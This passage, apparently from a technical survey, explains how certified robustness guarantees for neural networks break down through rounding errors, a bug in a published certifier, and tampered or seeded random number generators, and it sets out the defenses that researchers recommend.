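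Methods without noise also have rounding problems. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found label-changing perturbations inside the certified radius for over half of the random linear classifiers they tried and for up to 15% of images with a neural network. These figures include the effect of rounding in the measured length of the perturbation. When they used a strict upper limit on that length, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is not a safe fix, because the error depends on the data and the size of the model. Jin et al. recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards.

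Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies labels by limiting how much a network can amplify a perturbation. For a network they prepared to trigger a bug, the program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits were correctly labelled and certified at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of them. Their replacement uses exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof that the code does what the theorem requires, though the proof does not cover some rounding issues. Median smoothing needs a much simpler program, which mostly counts and sorts, but the pedestrian-prediction code of Bahari and colleagues still left out the safety margin for a finite sample.

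### The quality of the random numbers

The certificate also depends on the noise having the stated distribution. If a faulty generator produced noise with σ = 0.125 instead of 0.25, the box edge positions would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels instead of 5. The computed interval would shrink to 204.4–211.6, but an attack with ε = 0.36 could still move a linear predictor's median to 200.8 or 215.2.

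Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied what an attacker could achieve by tampering with the random number generator. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with several altered generators. The most damaging one made all the noise positive, which multiplied one certified radius by 81 and more than doubled the radius for 18% of the images they compared.

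That generator is easy to detect, since a standard test for Gaussian noise rejects it after 5,000 draws. A subtler version passed the same test at the 1% threshold that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends for its own randomness tests, but would have failed at 5%. This version overstated the radius by more than half for 7% of images, and by at most a factor of six. The NIST tests detected it reliably only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits, although the recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits.

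Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing random number generators with much larger samples and several tests designed for Gaussian noise, and writing standards for machine learning. Running the full NIST test suite takes hours, so a system cannot repeat it for every prediction. Voráček and Hein's method removes rounding errors from the noise but still needs fair random bits, which a tampered generator would not supply. Even a sound generator gives predictable noise if its seed (starting value) is known. Developers often fix the seed to make experiments repeatable, so a deployed system should use a new, secret one.
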